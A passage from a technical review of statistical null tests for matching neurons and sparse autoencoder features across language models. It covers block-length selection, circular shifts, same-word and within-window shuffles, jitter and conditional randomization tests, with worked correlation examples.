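A text 1,000 times as long therefore needs blocks only ten times as long. The best block length for estimating a probability instead of a variance generally grows more slowly, as $n^{1/4}$.

Several methods estimate this length from the data. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, base it on the measured autocorrelations. Implementations should use the corrected formulas in Patton, Politis and White (2009), *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"*, because the original ones relied on a theoretical result that later proved wrong. Nordman and Lahiri show that the method's relative error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, the best possible rate. A more general method tries different lengths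 on shorter stretches of the data and scales up the best one, but its relative error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/6}$.

These methods for choosing block length may be unreliable for matching units, because they give bias and noise equal weight. For positively autocorrelated units, the bias makes the null too narrow, so a search over thousands of candidates turns up more false matches. Blocks longer than the bootstrap optimum are safer.

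Autocorrelation can also miss dependence between tokens. *Nonlinear spectral analysis* (2017) warns that automatic selectors may recommend blocks of length 1 for data that are uncorrelated over time but still dependent. The paper used blocks of 100 for such a dataset. A neuron's activations could have this property if they were large only in certain passages but varied randomly in sign within them. Blocks of one token would break up those passages and make the tail of the null distribution too thin.

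*Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) provides a more direct check on block length. Its algorithm resamples the data with blocks of several lengths, measures how closely each version reproduces the original autocorrelation, and picks the length beyond which the fit hardly improves. The algorithm averages the error over observing stations, but an average over a model's units would mostly reflect the fast units, which are the majority. A researcher should therefore run the check on the slowest units.

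The persistent autoencoders of Luo and colleagues suggest another way to identify those units. Each feature's coefficient $\lambda$ implies a memory of about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, and features with higher coefficients kept more of their signal at later tokens. For two units with the same geometric decay, blocks ten times as long as the memory lose about 5 percent of the variance. These blocks would be 1,000 tokens long for $\lambda=0.99$ and 10,000 for the maximum of 0.999. They may still be too short if activations stay similar throughout a document, as Cagnetta and Acevedo found, so whole documents are the best blocks when there are enough of them.

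### When there is only one long text

A novel, a long conversation or an agent transcript (the record of an AI system's actions and their results) can't be divided into independent documents. Permuting its sections would destroy any drift that lasts longer than a section. A shift keeps that drift, so it is still the right method, preferably in Harris's linear form, which avoids wrapping.

A linear shift can move in steps longer than one token, because if the scores at all shifts form a stationary sequence, so do the scores at every thousandth shift. For a book read in 97 separate windows, each step should be one window, so that each token is always paired with one at the same position in its window. Testing at the 5 percent level takes 19 steps in each direction and leaves 59 windows in the central segment. The statistics need to be similar from window to window throughout the book, but they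 can vary with position inside a window.

A transcript that fits into one context window is harder to test, because any shift pairs activations from different context positions. With 200,000 tokens and shifts in steps of 1,000, the same test discards 38,000 tokens from one model's sequence and still assumes that at least one of the two units is stationary along the context. Collecting more transcripts and swapping them would avoid that assumption.

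Shift nulls are rare in this field, and no published study appears to have used a circular-shift null when matching the units of two text-only language models. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* shifts sparse autoencoder features, but they come from multimodal models. Shuffling is still common, although *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) warns that a shuffled-word null "makes sharing look ubiquitous". In that paper, the overlap between the six leading directions of models from different families was 0.698, compared with 0.025 after shuffling.

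In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models trained on electrical brain recordings from the scalp with one another and with vision and language models. The data came from six people watching the same 180 minutes of a television series and were cut into windows of 5 to 10 seconds. For the null, Waehner and colleagues rotated one model's sequence of windows through every possible shift, applying the same rotation to all layers before picking the best pair of layers.

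Larger versions of one brain model shared more nearest neighbours with a vision model, but the score under rotation rose about as fast. This suggests the larger versions were mostly capturing slow changes over time rather than converging with the vision model. A shuffle would have destroyed those slow changes, so the trend could have looked like convergence. Most of the unrotated scores still exceeded the rotation null, including all 78 nearest-neighbour comparisons between brain models from different families.

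The shift has limits here too. Waehner and colleagues assume that the sequence is approximately stationary when joined into a loop. The recording consists of ten episodes, and most rotations move the episode starts out of alignment. Any structure the episodes share, such as opening titles, could therefore raise the real score above the null, just as token position can in packed text.

### Computing every shift at once

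Calculating the correlation at all $n$ circular shifts directly takes about $n^2$ multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, an efficient way to split a sequence into waves, reduces this to the order of $n\log n$. Adedayo (2026), in *fastC-GC and fastC-GC*, uses it to test for links between time series. For two standardized sequences $x$ and $y$, the correlations at all shifts are

$$(r_0,\ldots,r_{n-1}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\overline{\mathcal{F}(x)}\odot\mathcal{F}(y)\right),$$

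where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, the bar is complex conjugation, and $\odot$ multiplies the two transforms entry by entry. For 100,000 tokens, this replaces ten billion multiplications with a few million operations.

To build the null for a best match, the researcher keeps one running maximum per shift:

1. Compute the correlations of unit $i$ with one candidate at all $n$ shifts.
2. At each shift, replace the stored maximum if the new correlation is higher.
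3. Repeat for every candidate in the other model.

The entry for a shift of zero is then the real best-match score, and the others are its surrogates.

Counting the overlap between two very sparse on-off units at every shift doesn't require a Fourier transform. If each unit is active at 100 tokens, subtracting every active position in one from every active position in the other gives 10,000 differences. The number of times a difference occurs is the number of tokens where both units are active at that shift. Shifts that don't appear among the differences have no overlap.

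With all $n$ shifts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/n$, so the threshold of 0.005 that Adedayo uses in one test requires at least 200 time steps. Adedayo also cautions that computing every shift doesn't make the test valid unless all shifts are equally likely.

Like the grid cell studies, Bhandari sets a minimum shift, in this case 30 steps in either direction. In text, a shift of 30 tokens may not reach the next paragraph, so the minimum should be at least one full window if the null is meant to remove agreement on topic.

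However, a minimum shift weakens the guarantee for small p-values here too. With a minimum of 1,024 tokens in a sequence of 99,328, up to one unrelated pair in 97 could beat every allowed shift, even if all rotations are equally probable. Computing tens of thousands of token shifts therefore doesn't guarantee a p-value below the 0.01 available from 96 whole-window shifts.

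## Holding word identity or topic fixed

Shuffles, document swaps and circular shifts all test whether two units are independent. When two models are given the same text, units that respond to the same word correlate even if the models have nothing else in common. All three nulls destroy this correlation, so a small p-value may show only that both models received the same input.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, measured how shared input affects similarity scores between image networks. They used centred kernel alignment, which computes the similarity between every two images in each network, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. In the first layer, two networks with randomized weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and a copy trained further on related images scored only 0.95. Images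 that look alike produce similar activations even in a random network, so the random pair scored high without having learned anything in common.

Cui and colleagues then fitted the similarities between the raw images to each network's similarities and subtracted the fit. The scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. In a larger test, they compared 50 pairs of separately trained networks with pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected score distinguished all 50 trained pairs from the random ones, while the uncorrected score distinguished at most 28 percent. In the last four blocks, the corrected score distinguished almost none.

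An independence null is still useful as a minimum, because a match weaker than the best one expected by chance doesn't need to be explained by shared words or features. To support a claim about shared features, a match must beat a null with the right spread, but that is not enough. The next step is to hold the words or the topic fixed and test what remains.

### How many units respond to particular words

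The objection matters because many units depend on single words. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers detected a particular token or short sequence of tokens, and larger models had more token detectors.

Sparse autoencoder features can depend on single words even when the underlying model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models that had either learned or random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these judgements were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained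 one.

Features from the random models tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector at every token, so that the same word had a different input each time. Accuracy fell almost to chance. A consistent vector for each word, which even an untrained model has, therefore seems to be enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

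Two untrained models could then have many matching features that detect the same words. Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks, but they compared neurons. A random neuron responds to a mixture of many words, which an autoencoder might separate.

Features that seem to represent something abstract can depend on a few words. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Activation rose significantly for 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

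That range counts increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, which makes finding an effect more likely. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the share was 23 to 66 percent in the 14 main combinations. Ma and colleagues also tested 248 features that did not respond to inserted tokens. For each, a language model found ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. The percentages may differ for features chosen in other ways, but a large difference in activation between two kinds of text is weak evidence that a feature represents what distinguishes them.

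### Shuffling among occurrences of the same word

A restricted permutation exchanges only positions that share a stated property. To hold the current word fixed:

1. Group the token positions by the word at each position.
2. Shuffle the second model's rows within each group, moving all its units together.
3. Recompute the score, including any search for best matches.

Each surrogate then pairs an occurrence of "the" in one model with an occurrence of "the" in the other, usually from a different sentence.

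Suppose one word makes up 5 percent of a text of 100,000 tokens. A unit in each model is active on a random half of the word's occurrences, independently of the other unit, and never on any other word. Each unit is active on 2.5 percent of tokens, and both are active on 1.25 percent, so their correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.0125-0.025^2}{0.025-0.025^2} \approx 0.49.$$

All of this correlation comes from the word, because the units respond to the same occurrences of it no more often than chance. A token shuffle reduces the average overlap from 1,250 tokens to about 62. Its null is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the real correlation is about 150 standard deviations above 0. Shuffling within occurrences of the word keeps the average overlap at 1,250 tokens. The resulting null is centred on 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the real correlation is within the normal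 range of this null.

The restricted test can still detect a small amount of agreement beyond what word identity explains. If the units shared 1,300 tokens instead of 1,250, their correlation would rise only from 0.49 to 0.51, but 0.51 is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of the restricted null.

For any two units, let word $w$ occur $n_w$ times, and let $\bar a_w$ and $\bar b_w$ be their average standardized activations on it. The mean of the restricted null is

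$$\mathbb{E}[r_\pi] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w n_w\,\bar a_w\,\bar b_w.$$

This is the document-swap formula with words in place of token positions. If $s_{a,w}^2$ and $s_{b,w}^2$ are the variances of the two units' activations across occurrences of $w$, the variance of the null is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_\pi) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{w:\,n_w\ge 2}\frac{n_w^2}{n_w-1}\,s_{a,w}^2\,s_{b,w}^2.$$

If all tokens belong to one group, the mean is 0 and the variance is $1/(n-1)$, as for the token shuffle. In the example, the restricted null is wider than the token shuffle's null because all the variation is among the 5,000 occurrences of one word.

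It matters which property the null holds fixed. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* exchanges labels only among words of equal length, and even an untrained encoder beats that null. The paper notes that length is only one aspect of a word's form. Two image encoders also process the same letters, which may make their activations similar even when one of them does not group words by meaning. One such model had a centred kernel alignment of 0.54 with a caption-trained encoder, higher than the 0.48 for DINOv3-7B, which does group words by meaning.

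In that study, comparing scores across models was more informative than testing each model against the null. The two large DINOv3 models that group words by meaning shared 12 to 14 percent of each word's ten nearest neighbours with text encoders, while vision models without detectable grouping shared at most 5 percent. All of these models beat the equal-length null, so the p-values did not separate the two groups.

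### Conditional randomization tests

Restricted permutation is a special case of the conditional randomization test, which holds part of the data fixed and redraws the rest. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) explains the method for experiments in which a subject's actions affect later stimuli.

In one simulated task, a stimulus appears only after the subject has not pressed a button for a random interval between 0.5 and 1 second. The next press earns a reward. The researcher wants to know whether the subject can see the stimulus. But stimulus times depend on earlier presses, so the stimuli and presses are related even if the subject sees nothing. Rejecting complete independence therefore wouldn't show that the subject sees the stimulus, just as it wouldn't show that two units are related beyond responding to the same word.

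The test has three steps:

1. Choose a part of the data $X$ to hold fixed, written $S(X)$. In this task, it contains the presses and rewards.
2. Draw new data from the distribution $P[X \mid S(X)]$ that the null hypothesis implies. Here this means redrawing each interval from the values that would have led to a reward for the same press.
3. Compute the score on many such draws and find the rank of the real score among them.

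If the null hypothesis is true, the real data are another draw from the null distribution, so the p-value is exact at any sample size. At the 5 percent level, Harris and Miller's test gave a significant result in 48 and 45 of 1,000 simulations for two strategies that ignored the stimulus, and in 997 for a subject who responded to it.

When a researcher matches units, $S(X)$ contains the text, the first model's activations and the second model's collection of rows for each word. Only the order of the rows within each word changes. Harris and Miller's intervals had a known distribution because a computer drew them at random. No one randomizes a neuron's activations across the occurrences of a word, so the researcher has to assume that every order within a word is equally likely.

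Text can violate this assumption. Suppose the word in the earlier example occurs 50 times in each of 100 documents, and each unit is active on every occurrence in a random half of the documents. If the two units choose their documents independently, their correlation still averages 0.49, but with a standard deviation of 0.05. The same-word shuffle gives a standard deviation of only 0.007, because it treats the 50 occurrences in each document as independent observations.

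Shuffling only among occurrences in the same document avoids this error and holds the topic fixed. In this example, each unit is active on either all or none of the occurrences in a document, so every surrogate is identical to the real data, the p-value is 1, and the data provide no evidence about agreement within documents.

Subtracting each unit's average for every word and then swapping documents has the same flaw as subtracting averages by position before an arbitrary shift, because the variances still differ between words. In the original example, the standard deviation of the surrogate correlations would be about 4.5 times too small.

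### What restriction costs

A same-word shuffle has few ways to rearrange the tokens of a rare word, and it can't move a word that occurs only once. On average, it leaves one token aligned for every distinct word, just as a document swap leaves one document in place. If a text of 100,000 tokens has 10,000 distinct words, a tenth of its tokens stay aligned in a typical surrogate. If two units are both active on the same single occurrence of a word that appears five times, the p-value can't be much below 1/5.

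Finer restrictions make this problem worse. A unit that is active after commas depends on the previous token, so holding the current word fixed doesn't fully account for it. The researcher could exchange only positions that share both the current and previous token. But if the text has 50,000 distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens, half its tokens stay aligned on average, and the surrogates keep much of the relation they are meant to remove.

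Conditioning on too much of the text leaves nothing to test. A language model's activation at a token is determined by the text up to that token. If the researcher exchanges only positions with identical preceding text, there is almost nothing to exchange, because almost every position's preceding text is unique. Harris and Miller describe the same limit in a task where a subject chooses left or right and may receive a reward for matching the stimulus. If every correct choice earned a reward and no wrong choice did, the choice and reward together would reveal the stimulus, leaving nothing to redraw. The test therefore needs rewards that are partly random.

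Restricting the surrogates can also keep the test from detecting the relation of interest. Two units that are active on every occurrence of "hospital" and nowhere else have a correlation of 1 in both the real data and every same-word surrogate, so their p-value is 1.

### Shuffling within a few tokens

Topic is easier to hold fixed than word identity because neighbouring tokens usually share it. A researcher can cut each document into windows of, say, ten tokens and shuffle the second model's rows within each window. Each surrogate keeps the passage's topic, the number of active tokens per window and the approximate position in the context, but loses the exact token alignment between the two models.

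Jitter, a similar method from neuroscience, tests whether neurons fire together at precise moments, as do small random shifts of whole spike trains. In *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, Amarasingham, Harrison and colleagues (2011) simulated two neurons whose firing rates rose and fell together in 100 one-second trials, but whose spikes were otherwise independent. The neurons fired within a millisecond of each other 575 times, compared with about 500 expected for two unrelated neurons with steady rates of 50 spikes per second.

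Shuffling the trials correctly showed that the neurons were not independent, but it could not separate precise timing from shared changes in firing rate. To separate the two, Amarasingham and colleagues divided time into 20-millisecond windows and moved each spike to a random moment within its window. The jittered copies keep the number of spikes in every window, and therefore most of the coincidences that slow changes in rate produce. *Analysis of spiking synchrony in visual cortex* uses windows of the same length to separate tight from looser synchrony.

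The null hypothesis is that, given the number of spikes in each window, every arrangement within the windows is equally likely. Jitter is therefore another conditional test, and its windows must not depend on where the spikes fell. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* instead moves each spike by a random amount around its original time. Amarasingham and colleagues argue that this kind of jitter is not a valid hypothesis test. Each window is centred on an original spike, so holding the centres fixed also fixes the spikes and leaves nothing to vary. For the same reason, researchers working with text should cut windows at fixed token positions, not around a unit's active tokens.

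The table shows the centres of three nulls for different pairs of units. The units in the first two pairs respond to a word that occurs at random positions and makes up 5 percent of tokens. The third pair is the earlier pair of medical units, each active on its own random fifth of the tokens in medical documents. To keep the example simple, medical documents use the same words as other documents.

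| Pair of units | Real correlation | Token shuffle | Shuffle within the same word | Shuffle within ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, each on its own half of the occurrences | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Same word, both on the same half of the occurrences | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Same topic, independent tokens | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The same-word shuffle accounts for the shared word but not the shared topic, and the ten-token shuffle does the reverse. To hold both fixed, a shuffle must exchange only occurrences of the same word within the same passage. Few words repeat within ten tokens, so the passage would have to be much longer, probably a whole document.

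Jitter can still be too lenient for units that fire in runs, because shuffling within a window breaks up runs shorter than the window. Amarasingham and colleagues account for gradual rate changes within a window. They let the rate change linearly by up to a chosen percentage, then draw surrogates from the version that produces the most coincidences. A significant result then also holds for any smaller linear change. But this method still places each spike independently, so it does not preserve runs.

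They also recommend reporting an effect size alongside the p-value, such as the real number of coincidences minus the average after jitter. For two units, this would be the real correlation minus the mean of the restricted null. In the table, the difference from the same-word null is 0.51 for the pair that responds to the same half of the occurrences and 0 for the pair that responds independently.

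### Scrambling the text before the models read it

A researcher can also scramble the words and run both models on the same scrambled text. Token $t$ in one model still corresponds to token $t$ in the other, so this is not a null for alignment. Comparing the two units' correlation on the original and scrambled text shows how much of it remains without normal word order.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied units within individual models. They selected neurons and sparse autoencoder features active mainly for one language, shuffled the words within each sentence, and repeated the selection. They then divided the number of units selected both times by the number selected at least once.

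In Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. If both selections are the same size, an overlap of 0.7 means they share 82 percent of their units. The overlap was lower for sparse autoencoder features in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. Rewriting other scripts in Latin letters, while keeping the words in order, typically gave an overlap below 0.3.

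The neurons selected both before and after shuffling also mattered for prediction. When Verma and colleagues set these neurons to zero for Hindi, the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose to 2.79 times its original value. Zeroing neurons selected only from the original text raised it to 1.08 times, and zeroing a random control group raised it to 1.06 times. The effect was much smaller in English, where zeroing the neurons selected both times raised perplexity to 1.12 times.

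These results suggest that many units depend more on the form of words than on their order, but the selection favours such units. A shuffled Thai sentence is still recognizably Thai, so a unit that identifies the language would probably change little. Units that track grammar or the course of an argument might change much more. The study also compares which units are selected, so a unit can count as unchanged even if it is active at different tokens.

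Scrambled text is also unlike most of the models' training data. Some units may stop activating because the text is incoherent, while others may respond to the disorder itself. If both models have a unit that responds to ungrammatical text, those two units could correlate more strongly on the scrambled text than on the original.
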